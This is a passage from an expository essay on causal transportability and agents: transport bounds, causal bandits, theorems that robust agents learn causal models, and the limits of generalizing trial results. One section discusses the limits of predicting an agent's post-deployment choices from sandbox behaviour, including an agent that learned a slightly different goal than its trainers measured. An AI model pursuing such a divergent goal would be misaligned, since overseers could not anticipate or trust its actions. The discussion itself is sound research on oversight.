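To compute the bounds, the method replaces the hidden causes with a list of response types. If customers are either offered a discount or not, and either buy or don't, there are only four types: those who always buy, those who never buy, those who buy only with the discount, and those who buy only without it. Each type includes customers who were offered the discount and customers who weren't, which makes eight proportions in all. However complicated the hidden causes are, these eight numbers contain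 everything that matters for the bounds. A computer then searches for the proportions that make the target quantity as large as possible, which gives the upper bound, and as small as possible, which gives the lower bound. In both searches, the proportions in each source must reproduce that source's data, and wherever the diagram has no selection node, the distribution of response types must be the same in source and target.

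A prediction rule that does well in every source may do worse in the target. In one example, the target shares one mechanism with the first source and another with the second. A rule that is wrong 11% of the time in the first source and 6% in the second could be wrong 18% of the time in the target.

The number of types grows very fast with the number of causes. A yes-or-no outcome with five yes-or-no causes has about 4.3 billion. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism with a neural network, use the same network in every environment that shares the mechanism, and adjust the networks step by step towards the worst case. They prove that the exact solution gives a tight bound when data are unlimited. In practice, the search may stop before it finds the worst case, which would make the bound too optimistic.

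They tested the method on telling low digits from high ones in coloured images. Colour matched the answer 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed this link to change in the target. A standard classifier had a worst-case error of about 95%, and two methods designed to cope with changed environments had 90% and 65%, so all three could do worse than a coin toss. Training against the computed worst case reduced the error to about 25%, the lowest achievable. The comparison favours the new method, because only it had the diagram, but it shows how much the diagram helps. The same calculation works for a plan if profit replaces prediction error.

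### Using source data to shorten real trials

When the bounds show only that several plans could each be best, the agent can try those plans in the target. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it picked. Source data can reduce the number of tries needed, but it can also mislead the agent.

*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) opens with a case where the best action differs between Houston and Boston. In a simplified version, patients with a hidden trait do well only without a drug, and all other patients do well only with it. If 40% of people in Houston have the trait, 60% do well when everyone gets the drug and 40% do well when no one does. If 70% of people in Boston have the trait, the figures are 30% and 70%.

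Their agent knows the causal diagram, which mechanisms may differ, and which variables it can control. From the diagram it first discards combinations of variables that could never be the best ones to set. It then computes each remaining action's expected reward from the source data, or bounds on it where no transport formula exists. It can sometimes tighten these bounds further, since an agent that can't control some variable does no better than one that can. Finally, it drops every action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. In one test, four actions had these bounds:

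| Action | Lowest possible reward | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

The agent does not know any of the four rewards exactly, but the third action is certain to beat the second and fourth, so the agent never tries those two.

For the actions that remain, the agent uses a standard method called the upper confidence bound. It gives each action a score, made up of the average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, and picks the highest score. Park and Lee add one change: they keep each score within the bounds from the source data. Over T rounds they prove that

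```
regret ≤ 8 · Σ (log T) / Δ + a constant
```

where Δ is how far an action falls short of the best one. The sum covers only inferior actions whose upper bound reaches the best action's true reward. Tighter bounds remove terms from the sum, and loose ones leave the agent with the usual guarantee for learning from scratch.

In three simulated tasks of 50,000 rounds each, the agent's regret was 37%, 39% and 55% of that of the same method without source data. In the second task the bounds eliminated no actions, so all of the improvement came from limiting the scores. These were small artificial systems, and the agent had the correct diagram for each. If a selection node is missing from the diagram, the bounds may be wrong and the agent may discard the best action before trying it.

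### When the agent sees only a proxy

The agent may also be unable to observe what distinguishes the two environments. *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (Deng, Kyrki and Baumann, 2025) considers a car that must choose a driving policy to suit the weather but has only camera images. The source data record the weather, the image, the policy and the result. The paper assumes that the target differs only in how often each kind of weather occurs. A given kind of weather therefore produces the same kinds of images in both environments, and each policy works as well in that weather in the target as in the source.

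Under these assumptions the agent can keep what it learned about each policy in each kind of weather, but it must relearn what an image implies about the weather. If z is the hidden condition and w the proxy, the formula is

```
P*(y|w, do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|z, x) · P*(z|w)
```

The agent never observes z in the target, but in the simplest case it can work out how common it is. Suppose that 80% of price-sensitive customers and 20% of others use a coupon app, in the simulator and in the real shop alike. If 23% of real customers use the app, then

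```
share who are price-sensitive = (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 5%
```

In the simulator, half of all customers and 80% of app users are price-sensitive, so offering app users the discount makes money. In the real shop, only 0.05 × 0.80 / 0.23, or about 17%, of app users are price-sensitive. This is below the 25% threshold, so the discount loses money even with app users.

Deng and colleagues update this calculation after each new observation. For images, they train one neural network to infer the hidden condition and two others to predict the image and the reward from it. The two predictors start from what they learned in the source, while the inference network is trained from scratch in the target. They prove that the formula is correct and that copying the source's proxy-based predictions is incorrect.

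In their simulations with yes-or-no variables, agents that copied those predictions kept losing reward at a steady rate. The agent that used the formula avoided this but did little better than one that learned from scratch, because the problem was easy to learn. Its advantage was clearer with data based on an infant health programme and with images of digits, where it had lower regret than both alternatives over 1,000 steps. With the images, however, it did not reliably recover the true distribution of the hidden condition, and in one setting its estimate stayed closer to the source than to the target.

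These methods take the location of the selection nodes as given. *Exploiting Causal Structure for Transportability in Online, Multi-Agent Environments* (Browne and Forney, 2022) instead lets agents discover them. Each agent acts in its own environment and watches others act in theirs, as when several programs choose advertisements for different audiences. An agent adds a selection node wherever a variable seems to depend on its direct causes differently in another agent's environment, and uses the other agent's data only for variables without a selection node. In simulations, these agents found the best actions faster than agents that didn't look for similarities between environments. They still needed the correct causal diagram and enough experience of their own to notice differences, and there could be no hidden common causes.

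### Learning a plan without any trials

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must use a fixed set of records to choose a policy before taking any action. Confounding is especially troublesome here. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* that the hidden factor can also influence the situation that follows.

Liao and colleagues address hidden causes and differing environments together. As in the biomarker example, they take a different mechanism from each of two sources. The first source shows how rewards and next states respond to actions. The second gives the distribution of a side variable, such as the mix of customers, which affects results but is not changed by the action. The method also requires an instrument, which is something that affects the action, has no connection with the hidden causes, and affects results only through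 the action. Random breakdowns of a coupon printer could be one, since they stop staff from offering discounts for reasons unrelated to the customers.

The algorithm uses the instrument to estimate the effects of actions in the first source, then averages them over the side variable's distribution in the second. Because the data are limited, it keeps a set of models that fit them well enough and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across them. This protects against estimation error, but not against a missing selection node or an instrument that affects results other than through the action.

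For single decisions, Liao and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the smallest dataset, so quadrupling N halves the shortfall. The source data must cover the situations the best policy would encounter. In their experiment, the average error in the estimated effects fell from about 1.7 with 250 records per source to 0.085 with 16,000. Versions of the method that left out the instrument or one of the sources stopped improving at errors between 0.24 and 0.37.

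### Plans with many steps

The result of a longer plan also depends on the transition mechanism, which determines how each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Suppose the shop could issue loyalty cards that cost 15 each and earn 1 for every week the customer keeps coming. In the simulator, 95% of cardholders return each week, so they stay for 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 weeks on average and each card makes a net gain of 5. If only 92% return in reality, they stay for 12.5 weeks on average and each card loses 2.5, so an error of three percentage points in the weekly return rate reverses the choice.

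Such errors can grow quickly as a plan gets longer. Suppose that the simulator has a 1% chance of predicting the wrong next state at each step, and that each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. After one wrong state, every later reward may be wrong too, so the possible error in the total reward grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. It is at most about 0.1 over 5 steps, but can reach about 10.5 over 50 steps, about a fifth of the maximum total reward. These are worst cases, and the error is smaller in many systems. An agent that observes the real situation at each step can also notice a wrong prediction and replan, unlike an agent that follows a fixed list of actions.

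Liao and colleagues' guarantee for longer plans has the same squared term. With H steps and K recorded runs from each source, the shortfall is at most proportional to H²/√K, if everything else stays fixed. Doubling the number of steps therefore takes sixteen times as many runs to keep the same guarantee. In a small simulated system with five steps, their method's shortfall fell from 0.119 with 1,000 runs per source to 0.005 with 32,000. The shortfall levelled off near 0.055 without the instrument, and near 0.44 when the two sources were simply pooled. When they lengthened the task at a fixed sample size, their method's shortfall stayed roughly level while the bias of the simpler methods compounded. The guarantee covers continuous states with normally distributed noise, but the experiment used four discrete states, so the results support the general approach more than the exact guarantee.

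### A short real trial or a better simulator

If an effect isn't transportable, more source data cannot determine it in the target, as Jalaldoust and colleagues also note. So the agent needs new information about the target, from either observation or a trial.

A trial of the discount would be cheap. Suppose the simulator is right that the discount gains 0.40 per customer, but the shop can't be sure of this. Offering the discount at random to half of 1,500 customers would identify the better plan about 98% of the time. The 750 customers on the worse plan would cost the shop about 300 in lost profit. If 100,000 customers will come after the trial, choosing the wrong plan for all of them would cost 40,000. Settling the choice without a trial would require showing that the simulated purchase rates are accurate to within 2.4 points, with no records of a real discount to check them against.

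The case for a trial is weaker when the plans are nearly equal. At a 20% share of price-sensitive customers, the plans differ by only 0.08 per customer, and a trial would need more than 30,000 customers to be equally reliable. A wrong choice would also cost less. If the shop expects only a few thousand customers, it does better to skip the trial and pick the plan that looks best.

Improving the simulator makes more sense when passive observation can supply the missing fact, such as the share of customers who are price-sensitive. It also makes more sense when a failed trial would do irreversible harm, or when there are thousands of candidate plans and even a crude simulator can eliminate most of them. For plans with many steps, the agent can often test only the uncertain part. If the shop issues 1,000 loyalty cards and 95% of cardholders return each week, about 815 would still be coming after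 four weeks, compared with about 716 if 92% return. That difference is large enough to choose a plan if customers keep returning at the same rate in later weeks, but a four-week trial cannot establish that they will.

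## What an agent must have learned if it copes with changed environments

The methods so far start from a causal diagram that somebody supplies, but agents that learn by trial and error rarely get one. A neural network that has run a simulated shop through thousands of seasons may still adapt well to a new season. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent can't adapt widely by relying only on regularities that have nothing to do with causes.

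The coupon app shows why causes matter. In the simulated shop, half of all customers were price-sensitive, compared with 80% of app users. Suppose the owner puts the app on every customer's phone. If price-sensitive people had sought out the app, only half of its users are now price-sensitive, because every customer has it. If using the app had made people price-sensitive, the figure stays at 80%. The shop's past records look the same in both cases, but a promotion sent to app users that is profitable only when more than 60% of them are price-sensitive would lose money in the first case and make money in the second.

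An agent might choose correctly here by luck. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that chooses well under each of a very large set of such changes, and show that one can derive a causal model of the environment from its choices taken together.

### The three theorems

In their set-up, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment consists of a causal diagram and, for each variable, the probability of each value given the variable's direct causes. The diagram includes every common cause, but the agent need not observe them all.

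The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value using a rule that depends on no other variable, such as fixing demand at "high", adding two degrees to every temperature or swapping yes and no. A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities. Hiding some of the agent's observations also counts. Richens and Everitt chose these changes because an experimenter can define them without knowing the diagram. By contrast, making demand depend on price makes no sense if price already depends on demand.

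They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect any part of the environment that matters for utility, just as a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. And they assume that no single policy is best in every version of the environment. If one were, an agent could follow it and cope with any change without learning anything.

Theorem 1 covers an agent that is told which intervention has taken place and chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions. Its policies determine the causal diagram and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of utility. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments because it fails only when the numbers coincide exactly. For example, in a shop where only average sales affect profit, a variable might make sales more erratic without changing their average, and none of the agent's choices would reveal that variable.

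Theorem 2 allows the agent to make mistakes. If its regret is at most δ after every intervention, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the largest possible error in each of the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ. The recovered diagram may lack some arrows for weak effects.

Theorem 3 proves the converse. If an agent has a causal model whose probabilities are off by at most a small ε, it can compute policies whose regret is at most proportional to ε. This holds for any utility that depends on the model's variables. It also holds for changes that give a variable an entirely new mechanism, as long as the agent knows that mechanism. So an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for low regret after local interventions.

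### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

The proof describes a procedure that could be followed by an observer who knows the list of variables and the utility function, and sees what the agent chooses after each intervention. The following example takes its numbers from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.

Each day, a stall sells either cold drinks or hot drinks. It earns 1 if its choice matches what customers want and 0 if it doesn't. Customers want cold drinks on 70% of warm days and 10% of cold days. The agent acts on these figures, but the observer doesn't know them. The observer tells the agent that with probability q the day will be warm, and that otherwise customers will want hot drinks whatever the weather. The expected earnings are:

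```
cold drinks:   0.7q
hot drinks:    0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q
```

The agent picks hot drinks when q is 0 and cold drinks when q is 1. The observer tries many values of q and finds that the agent switches at q = 5/7, where the two choices are equally good. If p is the unknown probability that customers want cold drinks on a warm day, the switch comes at q = 1/(2p), so p is 0.7. A similar test for cold days, in which customers otherwise want cold drinks, has its switch at 5/9 and gives the figure of 10%. Since the observer set the weather by intervention and demand differed between warm and cold days, there must be an arrow from weather to demand.

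If the season affects the weather, the observer can next compare switching points under interventions on the season, using what it now knows about weather and demand. It can work backwards the same way through every variable that affects utility, directly or indirectly, including those the agent never observes.

If the agent is imperfect, the observer can only estimate p within a range. With regret of up to 0.05, the agent may switch wherever the two options differ by 0.05 or less, so the estimate could fall anywhere between 0.67 and 0.74. With regret of up to 0.10, the range is 0.64 to 0.78. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the possible error. If warm weather raised the demand for cold drinks by only two points, the observer might not detect the arrow from weather to demand at either level of regret.

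Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They recovered diagrams and probabilities from the agents' choices and measured how the errors grew as they allowed more regret. Larger environments would be much harder, since the running time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's version grows exponentially with the number of variables. The procedure is therefore more useful for proving that an agent's choices contain this causal information than for extracting it in practice.

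It also doesn't show how the agent works inside. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects to the term "world model" because the theorems concern behaviour, and an agent could behave this way without consulting any model. The theorems don't rule out an agent that is just an enormous table with an answer for every intervention. The objection is correct, and it matters to anyone who wants to find the model inside a neural network, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to trust the agent's plans, because the table would contain the same causal information.

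### When nobody tells the agent what changed

In the theorems, the agent receives an exact description of each intervention. The Alignment Forum post compares this to a sense organ outside the world. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one. An agent that can adapt without the description could also adapt with it, by ignoring it, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does.

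The argument is sound, but it applies only to agents that succeed. A stall agent that has no weather forecast and isn't told about interventions has to pick the same drink every day, however good its causal model is, and that drink will be the wrong choice after some interventions. Agents in sandboxes are often in a similar position. Developers can change a simulator's settings without announcing it, and the agent may get no signal when it moves from simulated systems to real ones.

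*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must work out from their own experience which environment they are in. For example, two shops might look the same from the till, but offering customers a loyalty card pleases them in one shop and drives them away in the other. An agent that does well in both must reach the till with different memories in each shop, because it can't tell the shops apart by what it sees there.

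For example, suppose that a wrong choice at the till lowers the agent's reward by 10, that the agent always reaches the till, and that its total reward in each shop is within 1 of the best possible. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the agent can make the wrong choice at most 10% of the time in either shop. Its choice depends only on its memory and its goal, so the memories it might have in the two shops can overlap by at most 20%.

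This forces the agent to remember a difference only if it changes the best action. If the same action is best in two shops, the agent can confuse them without doing worse. Yamin and colleagues prove that the local effects of actions can also be decoded from memory, but they need the stronger condition that the memory can predict how well the agent could do at a range of test goals, each of which depends on what happens in the next step.

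*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could plan in this situation. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of possible current state and possible change to the environment, and uses these probabilities to choose its plan. The method represents each change as an intervention on a causal model, and the planning problem keeps the mathematical form that standard algorithms rely on. But if the agent initially gives a change zero probability, no later evidence can raise it. If its list of possible changes covers only different simulator settings, it will interpret the real world as one of those settings.

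### When actions change the environment

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment fails in almost any useful sandbox. Deleting a file changes which files are left, and offering a discount changes who visits the shop. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) notes that the assumption limits the original result to a very narrow set of tasks.

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that an agent that adapts to changed environments must have learned a causal model, even when its actions affect utility through the environment. Their earlier workshop paper uses the example of a sprinkler controller, which gets a reward if the grass is wet and a penalty for using water. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler affect the grass.

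The workshop version requires an optimal agent and leaves agents with some regret to later work. It also assumes that the observer already knows the decision's direct effects, such as how reliably the sprinkler wets the grass. This is a serious restriction for our purposes, since the direct effects of actions are often what a simulator gets wrong. The restriction is weaker for repeated decisions, where the observer needs to know only the effects within the same time step and can recover the effects on the next step from the agent's policies.

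Even then, the rules must stay the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a farm where irrigation makes no difference in the rainy season because the soil is already saturated. A model recovered from two rainy days would have no arrow from irrigation to soil moisture and be wrong about the dry season. They suggest adding time as a variable or repeating the procedure for each period. Both require an agent that is already competent in the dry season.

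### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Their agent sees the complete state of the environment and receives goals made up of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent must achieve each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

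```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it cannot achieve together. Its choice shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices narrow down the probability.

The loyalty cards from the previous section made money if 95% of cardholders returned each week and lost money if 92% did. With a true return rate of 95% and δ of 0.1, the formula implies that an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps could still have an estimate that is off by 10 percentage points. At 101 steps, the limit is about 3.2 points. An agent must therefore be able to handle fairly long goals before its competence guarantees anything close to the accuracy this decision requires.

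Rare events are harder to estimate. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the same 101-step agent's estimate could be off by almost five in a thousand, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all. Agents that care only about the next state need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind has a policy that gives no information about the probabilities.

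They tested their method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents broke the theorem's conditions because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

This result guarantees a model of the environment where the agent achieved its goals. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose two variables always change together within a single time step. A table of what follows each action is the same whichever variable causes the other. The table is enough to plan for any goal in that environment, but not once someone interferes with one of the variables directly. An agent could therefore complete every task in a sandbox and still not know what would happen if a mechanism in the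 sandbox changed.

### What varied training forces an agent to learn

The theorems assume that an agent already copes with many changes. They don't show that training on varied environments will produce such an agent. If training covers only a few variations, the agent could memorise a good response to each. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full model, but they don't prove this.

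Domain randomization might vary the mix of customers, the weather and wholesale costs at random in a shop simulator. If an agent has low regret under all these variations and every mixture of them, this is good evidence that it has learned how those variables affect profit in the simulator. But if the programmer guessed the purchase rate, the agent will have learned the guess. Varying the purchase rate as well would help the agent prepare for different rates, but it would still have to find out which rate holds in the real shop.

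Mechanisms missing from the simulator, such as a rival shop's response to a discount, are a worse problem. Everything that happened in training is equally compatible with a real town where the rival is aggressive and one where it is passive. Richens and Everitt exclude changes that add variables or alter which cases are selected for observation, so their theorems do not cover the move from a shop without rivals to a shop with one.

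A language model may have been trained on text about price wars before it was put in the simulator, and this could help it in the real shop. But that knowledge would have come from the text, and good results in the simulator would not be evidence that the knowledge was correct.

The theorems also limit what any training method can achieve. If the training data are compatible with two causal models that call for different actions, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under both. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside transfer. Observations from the target can sometimes help solve it. Suppose a recession makes people more price-sensitive, and the shop's owner knows that it affects app use in no other way. If app use then rises, price sensitivity must affect app use, and the agent can learn this without an experiment that installs the app on people's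 phones.

### Predicting an agent from outside

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who has watched an agent in one environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had an internal causal model and chose whatever that model rates best. They also assume that the agent is grounded in its training environment, meaning that for every decision available there, the internal model gives the possible results the same probabilities as the environment does. Grounding is a reasonable idealisation for an agent that has learned by trial and error there.

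In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure, which has only the values 0 and 1, also affects whether patients do well. In training, 40% of patients do well on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models, here called A and B, that agree exactly on what each treatment does in training:

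| Share of patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0, even though they would have behaved identically in training.

The models can disagree this much because only 40% of patients in training had a blood pressure of 1. All of those patients do well on treatment 1, and half of them do well on treatment 0. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond with their blood pressure at 1. With the second drug, the share of patients who do well could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% on treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% on treatment 0. Treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 could be as low as −0.4, and treatment 0's advantage over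 treatment 1 as low as −0.8, which are the lower bounds Bellot and colleagues derive. Since both are negative, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

They call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative looks better under every internal model that fits the data. An agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. With only two possible decisions, the definitions are equivalent. With ten, an observer might rule out a dangerous decision without knowing which of the other nine the agent will make, and that may be enough for safety.

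Prediction gets easier when the new condition was already common in training. Suppose 90% of patients on each treatment had a blood pressure of 1, and patients who had that blood pressure and did well made up 80% of everyone on treatment 1 and 30% of everyone on treatment 0. With the second drug, 80% to 90% of patients would do well on treatment 1 and 30% to 40% on treatment 0, so any grounded agent that wanted patients to do well would choose treatment 1. Grounding an agent in several environments where experimenters have fixed different variables also narrows the range of possible success rates.

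But if the agent learns only that some mechanism will differ, and not how, no amount of data from the old environment can rule out any decision. The lower bound for every pair of decisions is −1, the worst possible. Moving from a sandbox to real systems comes close to this case when nobody can list the differences, which is one reason to be cautious about using sandbox tests to predict how an agent will behave after release. Some information about the new environment helps, but it may not be enough. When the observer knows that 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, but not how each patient would respond, Bellot and colleagues obtain bounds of −0.55 and −1.

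Real agents will not meet the assumptions exactly, and relaxing them loosens both bounds. If the internal model's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, the original bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88. The agent may also have learned a slightly different goal from the one its trainers measured. If it counts patients as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the trainers' measure does, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the two goals are related, both bounds fall to −1.

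These results are compatible with the earlier theorems, in which an observer recovers an entire causal model from an agent's behaviour, because the observer there sees more. Richens and Everitt let the observer see the agent's choice after every possible intervention, including the one in which a drug fixes everyone's blood pressure, whereas Bellot and colleagues let the observer see only the training environment. An observer in the hospital could learn more by telling the AI about the second drug and asking which treatment it would choose. If the AI answers as it would act, the observer learns its choice before any patient takes the drug, but not whether the choice is right, because models A and B fit the AI's own experience equally well.

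## What randomized trials show about generalizing to new places

Every transport formula requires knowing which mechanisms the source and the target share. Governments and aid agencies need the same knowledge when they copy a programme that did well in a trial elsewhere. Economists have tested some programmes in dozens of places, so there is a record of how often the results carried over and, in several cases, what went wrong.

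### Support factors

Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright made the main case for caution in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018). They argue that a well-run trial shows only that a treatment worked, on average, for the people in that trial. Whether it works elsewhere depends on support factors, the other conditions a cause needs to have any effect. For example, a television left on can burn down a house only if there is also a problem such as a wiring fault and something flammable nearby.

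If w_i stands for the support factors that person i has, and θ(w_i) for the treatment's effect on that person, then

```
average effect = mean of θ(w_i) over the population
```

Suppose that paying parents to bring their children to a clinic raises vaccination rates by 40 percentage points among families who live near a working clinic and has no effect on other families. If 90% of families in the trial live near one, the trial will find a gain of 36 points. In a region where only 25% do, the gain will be 10 points. Anyone who knows that the effect depends on having a clinic nearby can make this correction by reweighting the trial results to match the region.

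The new place may also lack the causal process itself. *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, describes a Rube Goldberg machine in which flying a kite sharpens a pencil. A randomized trial of the machine would find that flying the kite has a large, reliable effect on the pencil, but the result would be useless anywhere else. In a selection diagram, a shortage of clinics puts the selection node on clinics, and reweighting can correct for it, but a different machine puts the node on the pencil, where reweighting can't help.

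Repeating the trial is not a complete answer either. Deaton and Cartwright retell Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that learns from long experience that the farmer's arrival means food, but one morning he comes to wring its neck. To foresee this, the chicken needed to know why the farmer was feeding it. A randomized trial would have led it to the same conclusion as its experience did.

Deaton and Cartwright accept that some results hold in new places, and they use conditional cash transfers to explain why. These programmes pay families for sending children to school or taking them to a clinic. They need parents who want the money and don't strongly object to schooling or vaccination. They also need schools and clinics that are close enough and properly staffed, and an agency that cares whether the scheme works. These conditions hold in many countries, and an official can check most of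 them without running a trial.

### What defenders of trials answer

Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, economists who helped make trials common in poor countries, wrote in 2008 that "credible impact evaluations are global public goods". They meant that a good trial in one country can guide governments and donors in others. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre that runs trials around the world, has ranked programmes by the extra years of schooling they produced per $100 spent. Deworming in Kenya ranked first, at 11.91 years. Iron and vitamin A in India produced 2.61 years, scholarships in Ghana 0.17, and cash transfers in Mexico 0.01.

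Deaton and Cartwright object that the ranking can guide other countries only if the effects carry over. In its manual, J-PAL explains in detail how to adjust costs for local prices and population density, but says little about how effects vary. It argues that the original effect is safe to use because outcomes before the programme are likely to be similar in both places. This argument is weak because, as the first clinic example shows, two regions could start with the same vaccination rate but differ greatly in how many families live near a clinic.

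Defenders of trials also point out that non-experimental results generalize no more easily, which Deaton grants. Imbens puts internal validity first, and Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke recommend answering worries about one setting with more studies in other settings. Deaton and Cartwright object that people treat a forecast for a new place as rigorous because the trial behind it was rigorous, even though the trial needed few assumptions and the forecast needs many.

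Pearl and Bareinboim respond to the same difficulty by writing the missing assumptions into a selection diagram, where others can dispute them one by one. Deaton and Cartwright accept that the theorems show exactly which shared facts support which conclusions. But they object that the method requires a complete and correct account of the causal structure, and researchers run trials largely to avoid needing one. The remaining disagreement is about how often anyone knows enough to draw the diagram. The debate has since softened somewhat, and Deaton writes in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* that proponents and critics have learned from one another, at least to an extent.

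### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes an older worry about getting such knowledge, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. To show that two settings are alike in everything that matters, a researcher may have to learn so much about the target that the source study becomes unnecessary. For example, the New York officials could reweight the Los Angeles results by age only if people of the same age responded alike in both cities. The most direct way to check is to treat some New Yorkers of each age, which would measure the effect in New York without the Los Angeles results.

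Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher first works out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the source setting, then compares only the steps where the two settings are likely to differ. If every important difference at an early step would show up at a later one, checking the later step is enough. Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould on stored food, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers can't run the experiment on people, but they can examine how the human liver processes the poison and how much of it binds to DNA. In these respects, people resemble rats.

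The philosopher Donal Khosrowi argues that this seldom works for public policy. He distinguishes attributive extrapolation, where researchers ask what a cause did in the target, from predictive extrapolation, where nobody there has tried the cause yet. Researchers can examine the later steps of the aflatoxin process because people have long been eating mouldy grain, but a new school programme has no later steps to examine until someone starts it. Khosrowi also argues that the economists' reweighting methods run into the circle, and he suggests that they may need qualitative evidence, such as knowledge of how local institutions work.

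His criticism applies to any agent planning an action that is new to the target. Still, planners can usually escape the circle at least partly. Doctors may have good reason to think that people of the same age respond alike to a drug because many similar drugs have behaved that way. A planner can also observe a programme's first steps in a small trial, as the shop could with its loyalty cards. Such evidence is weaker than a trial in the target, and its reliability depends on how often programmes that look alike have similar effects. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott suggests that many difficulties in studying language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

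### How much results vary from place to place

In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2019) collected 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, 474 of them randomized. For each combination of programme and outcome, such as bed nets and malaria, she estimated how well the existing results would predict the result of a similar study. In the median case, the predictions had the right sign 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical prediction error was 2.15 times the average effect.

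If a programme's true effects followed a bell curve across places, with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2.15, about 68% of places would benefit and the rest would be worse off. Larger trials would do little to reduce the variation in results, because sampling error made up only about 9% of it. Vivalt therefore argues for using τ², the variance in true effects between studies, to judge how far results generalize.

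Programmes differed widely around this median. Existing results predicted the sign at least 90% of the time for bed nets and malaria, cash transfers and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For most outcomes of small loans and financial training, they did only slightly better than chance. This pattern supports Deaton and Cartwright's account of why the effects of cash transfers generalize. But the size of an effect generalizes much less well than its sign. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of the effect of cash transfers on school attendance. These range from −8 to +38 percentage points, and 25 are positive. An official could reasonably expect a benefit without knowing whether it would justify the programme's cost.

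Knowing more about each study helped only modestly. For each combination of programme and outcome, Vivalt picked the single characteristic that best explained the differences between studies. For deworming and children's weight, this cut the variance between studies (τ²) from 0.36 to 0.12, though with only nine studies some of the improvement is probably luck. For cash transfers and enrolment, with 36 studies, it fell only from 0.0010 to 0.0008. Across the whole collection, programmes run by governments had effects 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller than other programmes. That comparison is observational, so the gap may arise because governments take on harder places or run different versions of a programme.

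### Energy reports at 111 sites

A researcher who tests a method of transport needs both its prediction and the true effect in the target. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) reports both for a programme run by Opower, a company that mails households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households.

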